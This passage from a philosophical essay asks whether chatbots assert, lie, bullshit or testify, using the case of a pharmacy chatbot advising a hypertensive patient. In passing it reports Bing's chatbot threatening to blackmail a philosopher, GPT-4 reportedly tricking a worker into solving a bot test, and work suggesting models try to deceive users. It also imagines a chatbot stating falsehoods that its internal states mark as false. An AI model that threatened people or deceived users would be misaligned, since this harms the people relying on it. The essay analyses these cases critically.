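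They also cite evidence of states resembling beliefs. Marks and Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two models from the LLaMA family that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. The evidence for intentions is weaker. Todd and colleagues found internal states that trigger a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and Williams and Bayne suggest that these may play part of the role of an intention. But triggering a task like that is very different from intending that a frightened man believe something about strokes.

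Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare chatbots with a toddler who answers her father's question "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" She may have only a vague idea of what a zoo is and hardly any idea of what her father knows, but it would be strange to say that she has merely made a noise. They say she is on her way to asserting, as a child who takes a few wobbly steps is on her way to walking. They don't claim that chatbots resemble toddlers in other respects, or that a chatbot comes closer to asserting than a toddler does. The self-adjusting thermometer isn't a proto-asserter on this view, since it can't explain its readings or use language for anything except reporting a temperature.

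Green and Michel object that promising, asserting and betting don't come in degrees. Williams and Bayne seem right that at least the capacity to assert does, because children acquire it gradually. It's less clear how much an intermediate category helps with chatbots. When a toddler says "zoo!", her father fills in the rest and checks with her mother if it matters, as adults have long practice in doing. The patient is dealing with something that may be no more capable of asserting than the toddler but writes like a cardiologist, so his ordinary habits won't lead him to discount what it says.

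### The argument from causes

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) leaves open whether language models have intentions, but argues that they can't have intentions about anyone's mind because they can't understand causes.

He takes this claim from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and explains it with a study of church records from Murcia, in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, the probability of rain on a given day was 71 per cent higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The researchers attribute this to long droughts, which lead people to pray and also tend to come before rain. So P(rain | prayer), the probability of rain given that people have prayed, is higher than P(rain). It doesn't follow that P(rain | do(prayer)), the probability of rain if someone intervenes and makes people pray, is higher too. The records fit both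 the hypothesis that prayer causes rain and the hypothesis that drought leads to both. Pearl holds that a system that starts without any causal assumptions can't determine which hypothesis is true from any amount of such data, and that standard language models are such systems.

Tiehen then assumes that understanding minds requires a theory of mind, which is a causal theory with principles such as "belief and desire combine to cause action". A system with no grasp of causation couldn't have this theory, so it would have no concept of belief and couldn't intend to produce a belief in a hearer. If assertion requires such an intention, the system can't assert, just as it can't pray even if it produces the words "Please God, make it rain" at suitable moments.

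The argument depends on what language models learn from, and it looks vulnerable on this point. Unlike the church records, text contains reports of interventions. The claim about strokes, for example, summarizes trials in which researchers decided who would take the drug or the placebo. A system that learns from many such reports has more information than bare correlations in the weather provide. Tiehen could reply that the system still learns only how words go together in the reports. But the Othello network learned to represent a board from lists of moves alone, so one can't assume that a model trained on words represents only words. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial and says that he is mainly working out its consequences.

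Tiehen also has to explain why models do well on tests of theory of mind. In one study he cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about sixth-order thoughts (what A knows that B believes that C wants, and so on), while adults correctly answered 82 per cent. He suggests that people have to infer each other's mental states because they can't see them, whereas the word "pain" is as available to a model as the word "crying", so the model can learn how the two go together. He adds that a system with a real theory of mind would use it all the time, lying, pleading and threatening to get what it wanted, and he finds little evidence that models do this.

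Tiehen's main examples are from 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a philosopher that it could blackmail and ruin him, but did nothing further. GPT-4 supposedly tricked a worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out, but Tiehen accepts Melanie Mitchell's argument that the model did less by itself than the press reported. He grants that later work by Greenblatt and colleagues, which appears to show models trying to deceive their users, could count against him. These systems change so quickly that it would be unwise to rely much on the absence of such behaviour, though Summerfield and colleagues' warning about inferring minds from anecdotes applies to the new cases too.

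Tiehen acknowledges that his argument might not hold if to assert is simply to express a belief. A speaker may then not need the concept of belief, and models might be able to assert even without a theory of mind. He suggests that proto-assertion could be this kind of expression.

### Agents, and partners who are owed something

Gubelmann (2024) argues that speech acts are beyond language models "for now" because the models have no intentions of any kind. He calls his case Kantian and pragmatist. Using language is a way of acting, and acting requires intentions, which he thinks only a self-governing being can have. On his view, living organisms govern themselves in the relevant way, while a language model is a mechanism that serves ends people have given it. As Williams and Bayne note, he also stresses that the models have no interests of their own. Butlin and Viebahn need interests to make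 sense of sanctions, but on Gubelmann's view there is no speaker to sanction. One may ask why ends given by engineers should count for less than ends given by evolution. Perhaps the difference is that an organism dies if it fails to pursue its ends. But that wouldn't rule out an artificial system with something similar at stake, and "for now" suggests that Gubelmann doesn't mean to rule it out.

A moral argument leads to the same verdict. Freiman and Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker, since passengers learn the same thing, seemingly in the same way. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that passengers learn it in different ways. When one person successfully tells another something, the speaker cares about getting it right for the hearer.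 Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.

In a cooperative joint project, respect of this kind calls for respect in return, because accepting it and giving nothing back is freeloading. So if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe it to them. Almotahari thinks we plainly don't owe it. He would owe a friend an apology for walking away while the friend was talking, but he owes a chatbot nothing when he closes the tab halfway through its answer. He concludes that chatbots don't have discursive respect, and therefore don't cooperate or assert in the full sense. Some people tell him they feel they should be polite to chatbots, and he compares them to gamers who dislike hurting a virtual dog although they know it isn't a dog.

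The weak point in Almotahari's argument is the inference that a chatbot has no discursive respect for us because we owe it none. He suggests that we owe such respect only to beings who can suffer from its absence, for example by being made to feel small. But a librarian whom no rudeness could hurt could still weigh her readers' questions carefully and tell them things. If readers who walk off while she is talking treat her unfairly, the capacity to feel small can't be what earns her respect, and Almotahari needs another account of what chatbots lack. If they don't treat her unfairly, they owe her no discursive respect even though she has it for them, so his test would wrongly show that she lacks it. Almotahari does say that vulnerability is only one possible explanation. He also uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for one particular way of passing on knowledge, and accepts that very young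 children don't assert in this sense. His view is therefore closer to Williams and Bayne's than it first appears.

In a keynote lecture, Schlangen (2025) made a shorter argument of the same type, that chatbots produce only "loose talk" because assertion requires personhood and language models aren't persons.

At this stage, the dispute may be mostly about what "assertion" means. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili doesn't defend any one definition, but argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. This explains why chatbots seem to assert in one sense but not in another. His position seems the most sensible, although it leaves open which conception matters in a given case. A system fine-tuned for correctness could have the descriptive function that some conceptions require, yet fail all those that require a speaker with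 something to lose. That failure may not matter to someone who only wants the blood pressure threshold, but it will matter to someone who has taken the wrong dose because of a chatbot's answer.

### Sincerity and lies

People are sincere when they say what they believe or express what they feel. If a chatbot has no beliefs or feelings, nothing it produces is sincere. But it isn't insincere either, because it has no opinion to misrepresent, unlike a salesman who praises a coat he thinks is hideous. To lie is, roughly, to assert what one believes to be false, usually in order to deceive. So a chatbot without beliefs can't lie, even if it invents a clinical trial. The patient may still end up just as misinformed, though, and some philosophers define deception in ways that don't require belief.

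Some philosophers also use this point to argue that chatbots can't assert. They hold that only a being that could lie can assert, because giving your word means something only if you could have given it falsely. On this view, a chatbot deserves no credit for never lying, because it can't lie any more than a bathroom scale can.

The findings on internal states complicate this. Suppose the pharmacy's model has a state that tracks whether a statement is true, of the kind Marks and Tegmark describe, and that state marks "These pills have no side effects" as false. The chatbot produces the sentence anyway because the pharmacy has instructed it to reassure customers. That would be quite like a lie and unlike an ordinary mistake, in which the internal state is also wrong. Whether it was a lie would depend on whether the state was a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose criteria Williams and Bayne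 cite, think representations can be belief-like to different degrees, so there may be no sharp answer.

When a chatbot produces "I believe" or "I understand", the words may or may not track anything inside it. Conversation alone can't settle this, because training text is full of people describing their thoughts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a more direct test, in which researchers injected the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's reports about itself changed. In some conditions, models detected the injection and named the concept, so a model's self-report can depend on its internal state. But a model that sometimes detects a planted concept might still produce "I understand how frightening this is" only because nurses often write such things, and the test doesn't show whether anything in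 the model feels sympathy.

### Is it bullshit?

In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed a different word in their article *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, taking the concept from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to lead people away from it, while his bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it serves his purpose. For example, an orator who praises the founding fathers on the Fourth of July may want to seem patriotic and not care whether the history is right.

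Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which is produced without concern for the truth. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the system is designed to produce text that looks right. They also object to calling its errors "hallucinations", since the word suggests that the system is usually trying to perceive the world and occasionally fails.

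One objection is that indifference is an attitude too. Almotahari thinks that calling chatbots bullshitters may be too charitable. The orator's performance is shabby because he knows why truth matters in what people tell each other and ignores it. Almotahari argues that chatbots lack this knowledge. He compares truth with winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses but didn't know that players try to win wouldn't understand what winning is. Similarly, he says, people don't understand truth unless they know how to use it to govern what they tell others, and he thinks this takes the discursive respect that chatbots lack.

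If one rejects his argument about respect, this part of it fails too, but the simpler objection doesn't depend on it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, which a system without a mind certainly has. But a pebble also lacks that concern, so in this sense the word no longer makes the accusation that made it attractive. It is also doubtful that every chatbot is designed without regard for truth. When engineers fine-tune a model for correctness, its outputs depend partly on whether similar outputs were true, even if nothing in the model cares about truth.

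The accusation of bullshit is better aimed at the pharmacy's managers if they tell the chatbot to say whatever gets people to order and never check whether the claims are right. They are then indifferent to the truth, even though they know why it matters to a man with high blood pressure. "Your children need you, so order today" would be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense if a copywriter had written it with the same indifference, and it seems fair to say that the managers are bullshitting when they get a machine to write it.

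### What a test of Moore's paradox can show

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it can rain without my knowing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed this puzzle in the 1940s. The usual explanation is that speakers who assert something represent themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence denies the belief that asserting the first half conveys. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such sentences to test whether language models take account of what a speaker is doing as well as what her words mean.

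Zheng and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, plus Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model judged whether sentences spoken by an imaginary person called Robin made sense. Each sentence began with one of 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed". Robin then added "but I don't believe that" (Moore's version), the harmless "but that's okay", or the contradiction "but it isn't". Overall, the models accepted the harmless version most often, Moore's version less often and the contradiction least often, which is how people rank such sentences.

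To test whether the models had just memorised that a certain string of words is bad, Zheng and colleagues reworded the sentences and inserted other material in the middle. In every family, the models accepted the altered versions no more often than the originals. Then they kept the sentence and changed the situation. A teacher asks pupils to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense because she isn't asserting the first half. The models' acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when they wrote out their reasoning first and by 40 points when they didn't. For the harmless sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points respectively.

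The models can often tell asserting from reading aloud. Zheng and colleagues then asked whether they do this by thinking about Robin. A listener who does so should, after Robin says u, give her being in state s a probability proportional to P(s) × S(u | s), where P(s) is how likely the state was beforehand and S(u | s) is how likely Robin would be to say u in that state. The researchers described 12 situations to the models, including one in which Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. They asked the models how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation and, separately, how likely each situation was given what she had said.

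The two sets of answers often did not match. Most models rated Robin on the skywalk as someone who would say that it isn't safe, and who wouldn't say "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". Yet when they saw this Moorean sentence, they treated the skywalk as a likely explanation for it. When the models reasoned in writing, they accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations they had previously ruled out for the sentence, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning, which hints at why. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, that they used English sentences of a single pattern, and that larger commercial models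 might do better.

The study shows little about whether language models have beliefs, because Robin makes all the assertions in it. A philosophy student could pass the test by remembering a lecture, and her answers wouldn't tell us what she believes about the side gate. Inconsistent answers wouldn't show that she has no beliefs either, since people often apply a rule correctly without being able to give the reasons for it. The results bear more directly on Williams and Bayne's claim that chatbots have a partial grasp of the norms of assertion. The models do seem to know something about these norms, but they could know them without making assertions, just as a person can know the rules of chess without ever having played. A test of belief would have to compare what a model says in its own voice with what its internal states represent as true.

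The pharmacy's chatbot can produce a sentence of Moore's type in its own voice, such as "People who took drugs of this type had fewer strokes, but I'm an AI and I don't believe anything." The patient would be baffled if his doctor said she didn't believe what she had just told him, but he would probably take the chatbot's second clause as a routine disclaimer and go on thinking about strokes. This suggests that he can use the claim without hearing it as an expression of anyone's belief, much as he would if Robin had read it to him from a worksheet.

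## Is believing a chatbot a case of taking someone's word?

If the patient asks a pharmacist whether drugs of this type prevent strokes and she says they do, he can take her word for it. If a blood pressure cuff shows 158 over 96, he can believe that too, but he isn't taking anybody's word. Philosophers call the first belief testimony-based and the second instrument-based. The chatbot's reply about the trials is an English sentence, like the pharmacist's answer, but it comes from a machine, like the blood pressure reading.

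Suppose a man believes his pharmacist's claim that a drug prevents strokes, and also believes the reading on his blood pressure cuff. If his daughter doubts the claim, he can answer "The pharmacist told me", and she can take the matter up with the pharmacist, who ought to defend the claim or withdraw it. If she doubts the reading, he has to explain why he trusts the cuff and whether he put it on properly. A speaker who tells someone something takes on part of the responsibility for what the hearer believes, which a cuff can't do. Philosophers disagree about whether that responsibility gives the hearer a reason to believe the speaker or only someone to complain to.

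### A guarantee or a piece of evidence

Kant imagined packing his suitcase in front of someone although he had no plan to leave town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that he would be giving the onlooker misleading evidence without inviting them to believe anything. If he said "I am leaving town", he would be inviting the onlooker to believe it, and so would take responsibility for its truth.

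In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that this responsibility is what makes a teller's words a reason to believe. The hearer depends on the teller's free assurance that the claim is true, and Moran thinks this assurance is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view.

Hinchman defends another version in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005). A man looks as if he needs to know the time, so a woman tells him it's noon. If he gives her word no weight, though he has no reason to think her watch is wrong, she can fairly feel slighted, because she invited him to trust her and he refused. She would have no such complaint if he had merely overheard her telling somebody else, because she wouldn't have invited him to trust her. On Hinchman's definition, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer something when she asserts it intending him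 to gain access to an entitlement to believe it by recognising this intention, and he does recognise it. The entitlement is "prima facie", which means that other information can defeat it, such as his having seen her bang the watch against a lamp-post. Understanding her is enough to make the entitlement available, but he acquires it only if he trusts her.

The teller also gives her hearer the right to demand a reason for the claim if someone disputes it, a right an overhearer doesn't have. Hinchman describes a man, Stephen, who wants his partner, Anna, to see that she has been cruel to her mother, but knows that telling her will start a row. So he muses, as if to himself, that some of those remarks did seem a bit cruel. Anna may well come to believe it, but on the evidence of what Stephen thinks, and she can't insist that he justify a remark he didn't address to her. Similarly, someone who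 recommends a book but says "Don't take my word for it" still asserts her claim, but withdraws the invitation to trust her.

A system without intentions can't intend the patient to gain an entitlement, so on Hinchman's definition it never tells him anything. It also can't freely assume responsibility, so it fails Moran's test. Hinchman (2012), in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*, adds that trusting a testifier means relying on her attitude to one's reliance on her. For example, a pharmacist who realises that a worried man will act on her answer may look it up again before giving it. If the sceptics are right about language models, the chatbot has no attitude to the patient's reliance.

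The obvious difficulty for the assurance view is that speakers also lie and say things they have no authority to back up. In *The presumption of assurance*, Faulkner (2021) asks why an assurance should then be a reason for belief. He answers that the reason comes from trust, by a logic that applies equally to beliefs based on evidence. Other philosophers think an assurance is simply evidence, because a speaker who gives one stakes her reputation on being right and so tends to be careful.

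A guarantee from a compulsive liar gives her hearer someone to blame but hardly any reason to believe her. So it seems that responsibility can't replace reliability, though it may help to produce it. If it does so by putting the speaker's credibility at stake, a chatbot's output lacks this support, at least if Butlin and Viebahn are right that losing credibility isn't bad for current systems. Losing credibility is bad for the pharmacy, however, so it might take care over what its chatbot produces.

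### Reliability without a guarantee

Other theories of testimony begin with reliability and don't involve a promise. They disagree on a question that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* raises, which is whether a hearer needs grounds for thinking a source reliable, or only needs the source to be reliable.

Jennifer Lackey's theory is the best known of this type. Iizuka (2024) notes in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that Lackey requires testimony to be reliable but doesn't require the testifier to know that what she says is true. So a pharmacist who privately distrusts the trials could still give the patient knowledge of them if what she says about them is reliable. Lackey also defines testifying broadly, and Freiman (2024) quotes her definition in full in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. Someone testifies that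 something is so by an act of communication if, partly because of the act's content, she reasonably intends it to convey that information or others can reasonably take it to do so. The second alternative covers Sylvia Plath's diaries, which readers can learn from although she didn't write them for readers.

The reply about trials seems to satisfy the second alternative, provided that producing it counts as an act of communication. But Lackey excludes devices, because she thinks testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have "all sorts of different intentions, desires, goals, motives". It is hard to see why a theory based on reliability needs this restriction. If a reader can learn from a diary she was never meant to see, the author's wish to inform people can't be essential. Lackey may mean that a hearer has to watch for motives when relying on a person but not when relying on a thermometer.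 That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is like a thermometer, since the patient should be thinking about the pharmacy's motives.

Sanford Goldberg draws the line between speakers and devices differently. In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (2012), he defends the view that when one person believes another, the process that produces the belief extends into the speaker's mind. If the pharmacist carelessly misread the trial, the patient's belief is less justified, even though the patient wasn't careless himself. Goldberg denies that the process extends into a mere mechanism, such as a clock. If a chatbot is a mere mechanism, the arithmetic inside it isn't part of anybody's reasoning, and we should assess the patient's belief by how he came to rely on the chatbot.

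In later work, Goldberg grants that relying on an instrument can still be a way of depending on other people, through social practices and the expectations that go with them. A driver who buys 40 litres of petrol relies on the pump to measure it, and she expects that inspectors test such pumps. Chatbots could be part of a similar arrangement, but the patient would need some reason to think that anyone had tested this chatbot.

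### AI-testimony

Freiman thinks that theories of testimony exclude chatbots because of three assumptions, which he calls anthropocentric. The first is that a testifier must intend to testify, and most philosophers assume that chatbots have no intentions. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" for this kind of reason, though she accepts that a traveller who discovers that a machine is speaking needn't doubt the train times. The second is that a testifier must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent. Goldberg says that if a computer produces false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program. The third is that a testifier must be something that can be trusted. Annette Baier argued that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed and not just disappointed. On this view, someone who "trusts" a bridge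 really trusts the people who built and maintain it.

Freiman agrees that chatbots have no intentions, aren't responsible for what they say and don't deserve trust, and he would keep the word "testimony" for human beings. But he thinks the beliefs people get from chatbots' sentences are badly described as "instrument-based", because theories of instruments deal with signs such as a needle on a dial. He and Boaz Miller earlier used the term "quasi-testimony", as Mallory does, but he now proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state a claim or let someone infer one. An AI system must have generated the claim and an algorithm must have delivered it, with no other person directly involved. And receiving it must feel to the user much like receiving the same testimony from a human being.

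A defibrillator that plays "Attach the sticky pads to the patient's skin" fails the second condition, because someone recorded the sentence in advance. So does a phone that reads out a message one's brother wrote. For Freiman, a virtual assistant qualifies when it looks up the number of vaccine doses given so far and puts it into a sentence, because nobody composed or sent that particular claim. The similarity to human testimony comes in degrees, and a robot speaking in a calm voice is closer to it than text on a screen.

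The category is useful for identifying outputs that no human has checked, but it doesn't explain when we should believe them. Under Freiman's definition, someone gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the conditions hold and the claim is true. But a chatbot could meet the conditions while inventing a figure that happened to be right, and people don't gain knowledge from a lucky guess. The definition needs a further condition, most obviously that the system is reliable about claims of that sort. The condition about how the exchange feels doesn't help either. If the pharmacy gave its chatbot a warm voice, its output would be closer to AI-testimony, but the patient would have no better reason to believe it.

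### Can a chatbot testify after all?

Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, argues against the orthodox view that chatbots cannot testify. He presents the case for that view as two premises. The first is that an entity can testify only if it believes what it testifies, intends to testify it, is a responsible source of it, is an object of trust, and can assert it. The second is that chatbots meet none of these conditions. Faria thinks there are plausible reasons to reject both premises, and that some instruments, including chatbots, can testify.

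Hinchman develops a framework from the philosopher Tyler Burge. He quotes Burge's principle that a person may accept as true anything that is presented as true and that he can understand, unless he has stronger reasons not to. The principle doesn't mention the speaker's intentions or require the hearer to check the source's record first. The patient understands the reply about strokes, so if it counts as presented as true, he may start by believing it.

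Hinchman thinks that principles like Burge's are too strong even for human speech, since they entitle anyone who understands a speaker's words to believe them, including people she wasn't addressing and people who don't trust her. Applying such a principle to chatbots also raises the question of what counts as presenting something as true, since a base model continuing an advertisement produces sentences that look just like the advertiser's claims. Even if producing such sentences is enough for the principle to apply, a reader who knows that chatbots sometimes invent things already has a reason for doubt. Whether he should believe the chatbot then depends largely on whether its record is strong enough to overcome that doubt, which is also how he would judge an instrument.

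One could also stop arguing about the definition. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, criticises attempts such as Freiman's to revise old concepts for AI or invent new ones, for doing little to answer the important questions. It proposes treating AI systems as human testifiers only within a model, as scientists do when they reason by analogy. It relies on the philosopher Mary Hesse's discussion of the comparison between gas molecules and billiard balls. Molecules move and collide as the balls do, but they aren't red or white. Physicists learned by asking which other features of the balls the molecules share.

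On this proposal, the patient can treat the chatbot like an adviser he has just met, asking how often it has been right and whether other advisers agree, but he should drop the comparison for questions of blame or concern. This is sensible and avoids a dispute about terminology. But he has to know in advance where the comparison fails, and some of the failures are hard to spot. For example, a human adviser who speaks fluently about clinical trials has probably studied them, so fluency is some evidence of knowledge, but a chatbot can be just as fluent about trials that never took place.

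### Taking the output at face value

Iizuka focuses on the person who uses a source rather than on the source itself. He distinguishes beliefs we form by regarding something as a testifier, whose output we take at face value, from beliefs we form by regarding it as an instrument, whose output we treat as a reaction to the facts and have to interpret.

Someone who always sets her clock ten minutes fast sees 1.55 and concludes that it's 1.45. She learns the time from a clock that is never right. Iizuka concludes that an instrument needs stability, meaning a constant relation between its output and the world, and that the user must know that relation. We can treat people as instruments too. If a man who sees all colours reversed says that the sky is yellow, a researcher who has studied him concludes that it's blue. Iizuka found that ChatGPT, translating philosophy into Japanese, often rendered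 the technical term "defeat" with a word for losing a fight or a lawsuit. Once he noticed the pattern, he could put in the right word himself. It would be rude to treat a colleague's testimony this way, or to ask her the same question 20 times in slightly different words, but it's good practice with a chatbot, and millions of users can share the quirks they find.

For output that we do take at face value, Iizuka offers a simple calculation. Let *a* be the probability that the system's claim is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it's true and ignoring it if it's false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a claim is true, given that he believes it, is

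*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

A careful reader can get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. Suppose that *a* is 60 per cent and *b* is 90 per cent. Out of 100 claims, 60 are true, and he believes 54 of them. The other 40 are false, and he believes four. So 54 of the 58 claims he believes are true, which is about 93 per cent.

These figures are illustrations, and Iizuka stresses that nobody knows how well people filter what chatbots produce. People who are making something up may hesitate or contradict themselves, but a chatbot may give different signs or none. If *b* falls to 50 per cent, the formula gives 60 per cent, so a reader who can only guess gets no benefit from filtering. The patient is probably much better than chance at noticing a mistake about his own age, but not much better than chance at noticing an invented stroke trial.

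The taxonomy leaves out what may be the most reasonable attitude, which is to trust a chatbot's output as one trusts an instrument's reading. Iizuka describes someone who takes output at face value as viewing its source "as a testifier seeking to tell the truth". But a person can take a digital thermometer's reading at face value without thinking that the thermometer seeks anything. Likewise, the patient can believe exactly what the chatbot's sentence means because he has reason to think that such sentences are usually true.

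### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap* (2025), Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't testify. They start from the "responsibility gap", a familiar worry in the ethics of AI. When a machine causes harm, the machine can't be responsible, and the people around it may have had too little control to deserve the blame. Sparrow and Flenady argue that the same gap opens up when a machine produces claims. On their view, to assert something is to act, and to take responsibility for justifying it. Machines can't be responsible for what they do, so they can't assert anything, and their "assertions" in themselves provide no reason for belief or action. Unless a human being vouches for the output, it is "evidentially worthless".

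The premise about assertion comes from Robert Brandom, who holds that a claim gets its meaning from what it supports and what it rules out. Someone who claims that an object is made wholly of copper is also committed to saying that it conducts electricity and that it isn't aluminium. Claims also commit speakers to actions. Brandom describes a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the words without grasping what they commit a speaker to.

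Sparrow and Flenady base the premise about responsibility on a near consensus among writers on AI ethics. To explain it, they argue that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse, and that we tell remorse from irritation by people's faces, voices and movements. They ask what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They accept that this explanation is controversial, but say their argument needs only its conclusion.

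Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. He allows that we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell. When a person says the same words, we can use what she says as a premise in our own reasoning, but the parrot has committed itself to nothing, so we can use only the fact that its squawks go with red things. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI output is like the squawk. They admit that ChatGPT can produce "if something is red, it is coloured", but object that it can't stop when a light turns red or be responsible for failing to stop. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the argument has to depend on responsibility.

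If they are right, why do people rely so successfully on thermometers and satnavs? They answer that somebody has almost always vouched for the machine already. When the patient believes his blood pressure cuff, he is relying on its manufacturer, on whoever tested it, and perhaps on the doctor who recommended it.

Sparrow and Flenady think the community decides who is entitled to vouch for a machine's outputs, and that it should look for a rational person with the right qualifications and position. She will usually need some way of checking that the outputs match the facts, and her standing may come from a professional body or a history of sound judgement. She needn't be able to explain how the machine works, since it may be enough that she has watched it perform well over time. But if someone disputes a claim, she owes a reason for relying on the machine and can't excuse herself by answering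 "the machine said so".

It can also be unfair to treat someone as having vouched for a machine's output if she was unwilling to do so or could not check it. And the community may later decide that accepting the output was irresponsible, much as judges may revise an earlier decision. Sparrow and Flenady therefore say we can cover the gap but never close it.

### What a reliable parrot can't do

The claim that output is worthless as evidence when nobody has vouched for it doesn't fit well with what they accept about the parrot. Suppose a woman finds such a parrot and knows nothing about its training. She shows it 200 objects, and it squawks at all the red ones and nothing else. If she later hears the squawk from the next room, she has an excellent reason to think there is something red in there, even though nobody has vouched for the bird.

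Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the person who believes a machine is vouching for its output herself. They do say that someone who observes a machine over time and concludes that it tracks something is responsible for her beliefs. But then vouching amounts to drawing an inference and standing by it, which people also do with dark clouds, and the clouds are a reason to take an umbrella before anyone vouches for them. It seems more accurate to say that a machine's output can give us the kind of reason that clouds and parrots give, but not an assurance.

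Brandom's contrast also matters less to a hearer than it might seem. Once the woman has concluded that there is something red next door, she can work out for herself that it is coloured and isn't green. To reach that conclusion she needed one extra premise, that the squawks go with red things, and she got it from her test. A chatbot's user needs a similar premise, but it is harder to establish. Because the parrot does only one thing, 200 trials are good evidence about the next squawk. A chatbot produces sentences about strokes, train times and tax law with equal ease, and its record on one subject may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. McCoy and colleagues' test with the simple code showed that accuracy can vary even within a single task.

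So a hearer can get knowledge without an assurance, but he loses more than someone to blame. A speaker who knows she will have to answer for a claim has a reason to check it first, and to admit when she doesn't know. Her responsibility also continues after the conversation. If the pharmacist learns next week that the trials left out people with a condition the patient has, she ought to ring him, and she may well do so. The chatbot never made a commitment, so it has no such responsibility.

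None of this has to be lost permanently. Engineers can train a model to produce "I don't know", and a company can test its answers, record them and write to customers when one turns out to be wrong. But somebody has to decide to do this, and the patient can't tell from a well-written sentence whether anyone has.

### A reading that looks like a promise

The patient may reasonably believe the chatbot's first reply, about strokes in large trials. His doctor has prescribed the drug, which suggests that she thinks it helps. The claim is general and probably appears many times in the chatbot's training text. He can also check it against the leaflet in the box. The chatbot's output is then only one of several grounds for his belief.

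He should be warier if the chatbot adds that the drug will cut his own risk by 37 per cent. He can't tell a real percentage from an invented one, and his doctor's prescription doesn't support the figure. He also knows that the pharmacy makes money when he orders. If he knew how much the chatbot exaggerated, he could correct for it, like the woman with the fast clock. Since he doesn't, it would be sensible to ask his doctor about the figure.

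A mistake about what kind of source he is using can mislead him even when every sentence is true. Suppose he mentions that he takes ibuprofen for his knee. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of some of these drugs. If a pharmacist heard that he takes it and didn't comment, he could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to worry about, since she would expect to answer for leaving out a warning. He can conclude much less if the chatbot's reply doesn't mention the ibuprofen, but he may still feel that an adviser has considered his case and found no problem.

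He would also be mistaken to tell his daughter "the adviser promised me" and think this settled the matter. If she types her doubts into the chatbot, it may produce reasons, even good ones, but she will be consulting the same instrument a second time.

If the pharmacy tells customers on its website that pharmacists have tested the chatbot's answers about medicines and found them accurate, he can take the pharmacy's word for that. He then has testimony about an instrument, as he does when his doctor tells him the cuff is accurate. But nobody at the pharmacy has read the particular sentence about strokes, so the pharmacy is vouching only for the chatbot's general performance, which allows for an occasional error.

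Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This is like saying "don't take my word for it", so a frightened man who reads the notice on a pharmacy's chatbot should treat its replies as evidence to weigh. But the notice does him little good if the same page introduces the chatbot more prominently as "your trusted medicines adviser". The pharmacy would then be inviting the trust that its notice warns against, and he is likely to read the invitation and miss the notice.

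## Does a good argument lose its standing when nobody is making it?

The chatbot's second reply contains an argument that the patient should start the drug because his last three readings average 158 over 96, above his doctor's threshold of 140 over 90, and eating less salt hasn't helped. He can check all of this himself. If the premises are true and support the conclusion, it seems irrelevant whether a doctor or a chatbot presented them.

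### The case for ignoring the source

Suppose a woman walking on a beach finds a bottle containing a proof that there is no largest prime number. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the primes that divide it exactly must be missing from the list. Once she has followed every step, she knows that the primes never run out, whether a mathematician wrote the proof or a language model generated it.

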